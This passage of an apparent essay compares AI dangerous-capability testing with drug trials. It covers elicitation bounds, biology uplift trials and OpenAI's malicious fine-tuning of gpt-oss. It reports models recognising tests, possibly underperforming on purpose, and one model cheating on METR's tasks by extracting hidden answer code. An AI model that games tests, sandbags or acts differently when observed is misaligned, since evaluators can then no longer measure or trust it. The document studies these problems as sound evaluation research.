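A model's success on a test still has to be interpreted with care. It might be a fluke, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Barnett and Thiergart accept that success establishes the capability shown, but they warn that performance on a standard set of tasks may not predict performance in the world, where an attacker's problem could be harder or easier.

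### Turning a failure into an upper bound

Developers need more than lower bounds. To justify releasing a model, they want to say that it can't help anyone do some terrible thing, and they have only failed attempts to cite. An argument from those failures would run like this:

1. The testers tried at least as hard as any adversary will, with at least as much skill, computing power and access to the model.
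2. The model cooperated, meaning that it performed as well for the testers as it would for an adversary.
3. Nobody will find a better method of elicitation while the model is in use.
4. The testers could not get the model to do the dangerous task.
5. Therefore no adversary will.

This argument is valid if the test task is no harder than the real one. Testers only have to do at least as well as the best method available to an adversary, so they don't have to find C. That method could get far less out of the model than ideal use would.

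*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, treats this premise as a comparison of labour and skill. The testers stand in for the adversaries, so they have to be at least as dangerous. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and would probably each be more skilled. If that team fails, it is good evidence that lone terrorists would fail too.

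Testing provides much weaker assurance against a government. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a state's resources and expertise, and they add that testers can't easily find out what they would have to match, because that information is secret. Testers can have some advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model. But they lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, because attackers can then work on nearly the same terms.

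In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it "extremely likely" that existing evaluations would overlook routes to harm or draw too little out of the models. AISI's results support the second prediction for cyber tasks, where recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Because using the extra tokens was found to take no special skill, testers can more easily imitate an adversary by spending money, but there are also more potential adversaries to worry about.

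Barnett and Thiergart concede to optimists that a state with good hackers has little reason to struggle with a model that hacks worse than they do. That argument weakens as models improve, and it fails even for a mediocre model if the model lets an attacker automate work that used to need many people.

So testers can sometimes establish an upper bound, but it always applies to a particular adversary. They might support the claim that a small group without specialists could not do a given task with the model. AISI likewise uses its elicitation experiments to judge what actors with different skills and resources could get from a model. A drug trial doesn't need to specify an adversary, because the rate of liver failure doesn't depend on how much someone wants to cause it.

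Nobody can test with a technique that doesn't exist yet, and the 5% score for GPT-4 Turbo shows how much a new scaffold can change an old result. Redwood Research therefore restricts its argument to "stationary" deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. It says that a developer probably can't find a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. But the developer can repeat the test whenever methods improve, using the same published techniques available to attackers. It can respond to a worse result if the model runs only on its own servers, but if the model is open-weight, it can't recall the copies after learning that the bound has failed.

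Under those conditions, testers can work with the premise. They can say that they have tried every method published up to a stated date, though they can't rule out that a better one will appear later.

### Whether the model cooperates

Drug trials are often double-blind because knowing who received the drug can influence patients and doctors. The drug itself cannot detect that it is being tested, and a paroxetine tablet has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy.

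Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked 12 models to tell them apart, using up to five questions chosen to bring out each model's ability best. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of three companies' model families scored highest in its family.

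These scores measure how well models recognise tests when researchers ask them to. Li and colleagues did not measure whether a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether its behaviour changes if it does. They also had to use public collections of conversations instead of the developers' private records. They found that some apparent test recognition is a reaction to style, because how test-like a transcript looked to other models depended partly on which model had written it.

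It may be impossible to keep models from recognising dangerous capability tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that many of the risks AISI looks for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do in ordinary deployment. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task itself, however realistic the details.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this most obviously undermines tests of how it chooses to behave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. In a capability test, the testers usually ask openly for the model's best work. A model that knows it is being tested may still provide it, and the result is misleading only if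 the model holds back.

Models can underperform for mundane reasons. Redwood Research lists leftover reluctance to do harmful tasks and a habit of working the way a human would when another method suits the model better. It also lists deliberate underperformance, though it judged that models at the time were not capable enough to do this in a targeted way. Its main remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. If underperforming earns a worse score in training, training should tend to remove the cause. Researchers can test this remedy on models they have deliberately trained to underperform and check whether the ability comes back.

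The remedy requires someone who can recognise a good performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out, as does Redwood Research, that it becomes less reliable once a model can do things its trainers can neither demonstrate nor judge. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues formally that testers who see only a model's behaviour cannot set an upper limit on what it can tell apart unless they assume that it cooperates.

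How much it matters if testers fail to draw out an ability depends on the type of danger. If the worry is misuse, criminals may well fail to draw it out too, so the risk depends on whether they can do what skilled testers couldn't. But a model that does harm of its own accord might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, as Barnett and Thiergart note.

### When a model cheats in the test

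Models also visibly fail to cooperate with testers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June on its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to calculate a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

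GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
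|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The result above 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

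Drug researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. They can count the missing patients as failures, ignore them or make a more favorable assumption, and a sponsor who chooses after seeing the results can choose the rule that suits it. Stating the rule beforehand deals with that problem, and METR had a usual rule, but a rule doesn't recover the missing information. When a model takes the answer from a hidden file, nobody learns whether it could have done the work. Counting the attempt as a failure is reasonable for a programming test, but it makes the 11.3-hour figure look more like a lower bound than a measurement. In a cybersecurity test, finding the hidden file might be the skill the testers were looking for.

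*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often at higher reasoning effort, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models. If testers try to close the elicitation gap by giving a model more room to reason, they may therefore have more cheating to sort out.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

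## What randomised trials of AI assistance can measure

To find out whether a model would help people do harm, testers can recruit volunteers instead of playing the adversary themselves. They randomly assign some volunteers to use the model and compare the groups, as in a drug trial. The aim is to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

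### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

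The participants then worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

Participants knew which group they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff assessed them in mixed batches. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the statistical plan before they learned the group assignments. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended. That would be a warning sign in a drug trial, but they were still blind to the groups, so they couldn't have picked the mark to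 get a preferred result. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, although two each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication.

The task-by-task rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

| Task | Internet and models (77 people) | Internet alone (76 people) |
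|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells comes closest (P = 0.059), and among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (80% against 63%). The model group also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group had got that far. Because the steps follow one another and the same people take them, these 21 results are far from independent evidence of a benefit.

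### What the intervals leave open

Hong and colleagues' main result is a risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one takes the internet group's 6.6% success rate as exact, the true success rate with models could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. So the models may have cut these novices' chances of success by three quarters, left them unchanged, or multiplied them by more than two and a half. A fivefold or tenfold increase is not a reasonable reading of the data.

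The interval is wide because only nine people completed the sequence. With two more completions, the model group would have been slightly ahead instead of slightly behind. It would have needed 13 completions, against the other group's five, to show a significant benefit at the usual 5% threshold.

Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rates they actually observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If models had doubled the odds, about two in three such trials would have shown no significant difference.

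After the planned analysis proved too weak, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. This is a reason to lean towards a modest benefit, though a weaker one than a planned analysis would give. For the whole core sequence, rather than a single task, the same model gives an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

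### Whom a null result favours

A drug company usually runs a randomised trial to show that its drug works. If the trial is too small to show this, the doubt counts against the company. When researchers use the same design to test whether an AI model is dangerous, the developer hopes for a null result, and a small trial makes one more likely.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so uplift studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with that probability would take about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. The paper also proposes replacing a finding of "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance how much uplift they would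 tolerate and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. In its example, the worrying effect is a fivefold increase. Active Site's trial would pass with a fivefold limit and fail with a twofold one, and researchers can't use statistics to decide which limit is right.

Vaccaro and colleagues also tabulate nine earlier results from uplift studies, eight of them from AI developers. Four of the developer results appear without figures, described only as showing no significant difference. A reader can't tell whether these studies ruled out a large effect or were too small to detect one. One of the four had eight people in each condition.

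### Why answers on a screen came out differently

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which came out in the same month as the study by Hong and colleagues, reported a large uplift. "In silico" means that all the work was done on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or with only the internet.

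Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The abstract gives this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a hard test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts restricted to the internet had averaged 22.2%. The model group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology problem, the groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find.

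Only ten people answered the written questions in this study, a small sample to represent novices in general, and some participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online. Still, a jump from 5% to 28% is hard to attribute to these weaknesses.

The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks differ, though chance could also explain the gap. Converted to odds, the upper limit for the laboratory's core sequence is about 3 and the lower limit for the computer tasks is 2.63, so the intervals overlap slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a correct answer completed the task. In the laboratory, a participant had to ask for the right thing, notice if the reply was wrong, carry out the steps by hand, and keep this up for weeks. A model can help a great deal with the first part of that work and barely change the final success rate.

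*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a popular version of this explanation is complete. In that version, laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only through practice, and a chatbot can't supply it. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think tank, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For the DNA task, participants first had to work out which materials to use, a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. But many had requested other items along with the right ones, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination. Another four used a wrong method.

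That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did. Their success rate of 41% is about double the 21% that the original count implies. The higher rate may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose the right materials could also have been more careful workers, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. But many of the failures came from choosing the wrong materials, before bench skill could make a difference. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". As with Study 329, re-examining the original records changed a count considerably, though here there is no sign that anyone had wanted the lower number.

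It matters which explanation is right because models can stop giving wrong answers, whereas a lack of practice would persist through many model releases. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against treating inexperience as a defence at all, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### An average over recruited novices

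A randomised trial estimates an average effect. For a drug, that is much of what a health service needs to know, because it can multiply the average by the number of patients to estimate the total effect. With AI misuse, almost all users contribute nothing to the total harm, and one person who succeeds might account for all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly distinguish the worst-case uplift for determined bad actors from the average improvement for typical users.

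Suppose a model enabled one novice in a hundred to succeed where they would otherwise have failed, and did nothing for the other 99. Among a million novices with the model, 10,000 would become newly capable, but the success rate on the core sequence would rise only from 6.6% to 7.6%. A group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person, and if it did include one, the single extra success would be hard to distinguish from luck. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

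Trials miss rare drug reactions for a similar reason. But people who are unusually capable, patient and ill-intentioned may well seek out a model because of what they can do with it, whereas people with a vulnerable liver don't seek out a drug because of their liver.

The trial offers some evidence that success clusters in a few people. Participants had to succeed at the cell task before attempting the virus task, so anyone who completed both the virus and DNA tasks had completed the core sequence. In the internet group, about nine people completed the virus task and 14 completed the DNA task. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would be expected to complete both, but five did. The pattern was weaker in the model group, where about two were expected to complete both and four did. Some of this overlap arises because people who dropped out failed every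 task, but some participants were presumably also more skilled or persistent.

The trial provides little evidence on whether models help such people more than others, which is the important question for misuse. Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning ability or earlier experience with biology or with models changed the effect, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They had also excluded anyone with real laboratory experience.

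The obvious next step is a trial with trained biologists. Luca Righetti, the earlier trial's other senior author, expects such trials to be substantially harder, as he wrote in a METR post on the lessons he took from that trial. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and it is harder to judge whether someone has made progress on something new than whether they have completed an established procedure.

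### What the model can do and what people get from it

People in the model group chose how much to use the models, whereas patients in a drug trial are normally given set doses. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out why an experiment was failing. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single model.

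People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that extra use makes no difference, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help. To find out, a trial would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use or training.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better without their users. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This is an elicitation gap like those that better scaffolds and larger token budgets expose, but here the limiting factor was the participant.

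A trial measures what Righetti describes as the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. That is the right measure of what novices would have managed with the models of summer 2025, since real novices would have been clumsy too. But it doesn't show the most a model could contribute, because people get better at using models and others build tools on top of them, sometimes months after release. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

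Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, so that researchers can see whether the person or the model limits the result. This condition is easy to add to a written test but harder to add to a laboratory trial, where someone has to carry out the physical steps for the model.

The trial also gave participants advantages that a novice working alone would not have. They had a fully equipped laboratory, they didn't have to obtain any materials, and the researchers had divided the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. These advantages likely raised the success rates, but both groups had them, so it is less clear that they changed the uplift.

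### What the trial corrected

Despite these limits, people learned new things from the trial. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median predictions for the core sequence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

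| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate estimates. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but a group of 17 is too small to support a strong conclusion.

All the predictions for the model group were too high by more than chance can explain, since four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The predictions of proportional uplift, however, were consistent with the result. The ratios of predicted success with a model to predicted success without one were roughly 2.3, 2 and 1.3, all within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore ruled out a quarter of novices getting through the sequence with a model's help, but it did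 not rule out a model doubling a small chance of success.

Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The internet group's result may be more useful in the long run than the comparison. Righetti reports that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Benchmarks had not settled this, because a score showing that a model beats virologists on written questions does not show how a beginner with a search engine would do in a laboratory. With a baseline near 7%, a later trial that finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points will be much easier to interpret. The forecasters' median estimate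 of the outbreak risk was 0.3%, which they said would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without.

### Trials and the pace of new models

Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as they were released, so the treatment changed partway through. Researchers running a drug trial would try to avoid such a change. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session.

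Developers often plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it, and Righetti accepts that nobody can run a trial like this for each one. He proposes trials about every six months, each covering several models, with benchmarks filling the time between. This works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release when a trial's results are worrying. A trial can cost less than a benchmark. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, while LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. But Righetti found that few people could organise such a trial, which had taken a team of four more than a year.

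Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift looks too high. This requires data from many trials, and few exist. It also requires benchmarks that still distinguish one model from the next. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

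Researchers can also shorten the trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can keep up with model releases much more easily, and it measures degrees of progress instead of counting rare successes. But it compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with using no model, and it hasn't been tried on anything as slow as growing cells.

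No published trial appears to have repeated Active Site's experiment with 2026 models, but indirect evidence suggests that they would provide more uplift. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert on SecureBio's written biology tests. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better.

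AISI had come to a more worrying view before Active Site published its result. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies showed that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (a large language model). This doesn't contradict Active Site's result. Four novices with models succeeded at a hard sequence in that study, but so did five without, so showing that novices can succeed with a model does not by itself show uplift.

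After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right about 2026, another trial of the same size will probably find no significant difference and again fail to rule out that models double a novice's chances.

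## People who look for dangerous uses after release

After testing ends and a model is released, anybody with access can keep trying things, and a few of those people want the dangerous results that the testers hoped not to see. Drugs also reach far more people after approval than before it, but people who take a painkiller are not trying to have a heart attack. A clean test result gives much less protection against a hazard that people search for than against one that occurs by chance.

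### The same odds for a drug and a model

Suppose that one in 10,000 attempts to get a dangerous result out of a model succeeds, the same rate at which the drug in the earlier example caused liver failure. As with the drug, 3,000 tests would have about a 74% chance of missing the danger, and a million attempts after release would produce about 100 successes.

The first person to get a dangerous result from a model can save the prompt, the scaffold or the finished product, use it again and give it to others. The first of 100 such successes may therefore matter more than the other 99 together. An injury from a drug, by contrast, doesn't raise the next patient's risk, and lowers it if a doctor notices a pattern.

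Let p be the chance of success per attempt and N the number of attempts. For a hazard that strikes by chance,

expected cases = N × p

If one success gives everybody else the method, and people then use the method m times,

expected cases ≈ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] × m

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N attempts succeeds. It is about 95% when N × p is 3, so further attempts can raise it only slightly.

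| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that 3,000 tests miss it | Expected successes in a million attempts | Chance of at least one success in a million | Average wait for the first, at 1,000 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 | over 99.99% | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 | over 99.99% | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 | 63% | 1,000 days |

Making a drug reaction ten times rarer, so that it affects 1 patient in 100,000, spares 90 of every million patients. If a developer makes a dangerous use of a model ten times harder to find, somebody will still almost certainly find it within a million attempts, but it will take about 100 days instead of 10. In the extra time, the developer can strengthen safeguards and potential victims can repair their systems. So when others can copy a discovery, the time until somebody first makes it matters more than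 the share of attempts that succeed.

People already copy discoveries of this sort. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. Once one person trains away a model's refusals and publishes the result, everybody else only has to download it.

### Where the sum is too simple

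The formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of any real search. If a million people paste in the same few prompts from a forum, they make far fewer than a million useful attempts. Determined searchers, however, learn from their failures. A group whose chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000 per attempt and doubles after every 1,000 failures would have a better than 95% chance of succeeding within 5,000 attempts, compared with 39% for a group that learns nothing. Testers also learn, so 3,000 attempts by good testers are worth more than the table indicates.

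How much a first success helps other people also depends on what they can copy from it. A model's answers vary, so a prompt might work once and then fail for nearly everyone who copies it, but any working attack software it produced would still be useful to them. Other successes are hard to pass on in any form. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial had to carry out each step by hand, and they couldn't have shared that skill online.

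Some dangerous uses hardly need discovering. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes cases from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. One China-based researcher allegedly used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and the suppression of air defences. At one point the default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Much of this is ordinary engineering for an alarming purpose. Few people want such work done, but a model that programs well may be able to do it without any unusual trick.

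### Pills that people try to defeat

Drug regulators do deal with one hazard that people search for. Some people alter prescription opioid painkiller tablets to get a faster or stronger high. Manufacturers have responded with tablets that are harder to alter, or that contain a second substance that spoils the high if someone alters them.

The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), a guidance document without legal force, explains how companies should test these products before sale. In the laboratory, staff try to defeat the tablet's protection by both simple and sophisticated means, and record how much effort it takes. The FDA suggests that asking people who abuse opioids how they would do this may help. The laboratory results can show which alterations release the most opioid, so that later studies can use them. In those studies, researchers measure how quickly the drug from altered tablets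 enters the body, and then volunteers take it and rate how much they like it.

The volunteers' ratings run from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Let C be the average peak rating for an unprotected opioid and T the average for the protected tablet after alteration. The company has to show that

C − T > δ × (C − 50)

where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the company fixes in the protocol. If the unprotected drug scores 80 and δ is 0.3, the protected tablet must score more than 9 points lower. The unprotected opioid also serves as a positive control, like moxifloxacin in the heart-rhythm studies. It has to beat a placebo by a margin of at least 15 points, which confirms that the volunteers can tell an attractive drug from a dummy.

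As in a dangerous capability evaluation, the testers play the adversary rather than waiting to see what happens to patients who take the tablets as prescribed. One successful attack is also very informative, and the FDA tells companies that once they have defeated the protection, they needn't try more sophisticated methods. As with capability evaluations, publishing a full account of the attack would help abusers, so the FDA allows the label to describe the laboratory work in general terms to avoid "creating a road map".

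Abuse-liability testing, as this work is called, is a better model for AI testing than counting side effects, but it fits tests of safeguards better than tests of capabilities. Laboratories testing an opioid tablet already know what the drug does, so they only have to find out how well the tablet's barrier to abuse holds. AI testers often don't know whether a model that refuses a request has the dangerous capability at all. The FDA can also direct companies to "known or expected routes of abuse", of which a tablet has only a few, while nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

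### The withdrawal of Opana ER

Even though people can take a drug by only a few routes, a tablet designed to resist tampering can do harm that its maker didn't intend. In 2006 the FDA approved Opana ER, an extended-release form of the opioid oxymorphone, for people who needed pain relief around the clock. In 2012 its maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, replaced it with a version meant to be harder to alter for snorting or injecting. According to the FDA (2017), the new version met the standards for approval, but the data didn't show that it could be expected to reduce abuse meaningfully. The agency refused to let Endo describe it on the label as potentially abuse-deterrent.

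People who abused the drug then shifted from snorting to injecting it. The FDA linked injecting the new version to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In March 2017 a committee of outside experts voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. On June 8 the FDA asked Endo to take it off the market. The agency had never before tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed the next month (Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

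The tests before sale were of some use because they kept a reassuring claim off the label. But the FDA based its decision to seek withdrawal on data collected after the product went on sale, which showed that abusers had switched from snorting to injecting. The 2015 guidance, issued about three years after the new tablets went on sale, had warned of this kind of shift. Blocking snorting but not injecting may push people towards injecting, which carries a greater risk of infection.

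AI developers could face the same problem. If a company makes its model refuse more requests, some attackers will switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Testers who measure only refusals would still count the change as a success. They would also have to study what attackers do after a refusal, which is harder to do in a laboratory.

Supply still limits the damage from opioids, but it may not limit the damage from models in the same way. A person who learns how to get around a tablet's protections against misuse can teach a hundred others, but each of them needs more tablets. People who copy a way of misusing a model need only access to the model and some computing power.

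### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI published the parameters of its model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. This is close to what the FDA asks of opioid makers. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that developers had estimated the harms of recent open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An attacker can retrain such a model, so measuring its refusals is rather like testing an opioid tablet only while it is intact.

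The team imagined an adversary who was an expert in machine learning, could collect relevant data, and had millions of dollars to spend on computing. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equivalent from scratch. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused them. The model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

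The retraining helped gpt-oss a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, it beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on a set of tests from SecureBio. The retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. Neither model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints, and most of gpt-oss's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

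OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues also extended the curve of success against the number of attempts, and estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private machine. On a live system, needing so many attempts would probably deter someone who wanted to stay unnoticed. So the simple arithmetic overstates how fast people can search when each failure might expose them.

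OpenAI's team had better training methods than most outsiders, but it worked for a limited time with 2025 techniques. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were small and incomplete, their scaffolds were basic, and further training on biological texts might add to the model's knowledge. Their worst-case estimate is therefore a serious attempt at an upper bound for one sort of adversary.

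METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and pointed to some gaps. OpenAI did not ask it to consider richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own business and then publishes the result. OpenAI also never published clear criteria for a "High" rating. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry beforehand, but didn't share them. Readers therefore can't tell how close the model came to a "High" rating, although they can see how hard OpenAI tried.

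OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological abilities of the open-weight models already available. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The FDA also compares each new protected tablet with those on sale, but its standard rises as products improve, because a tablet that is easier to defeat than an approved rival may not qualify for an abuse-deterrent label. With open-weight models, each release instead makes the next one look less risky by comparison. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to the "High" level or beyond.

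### An espionage campaign with Claude

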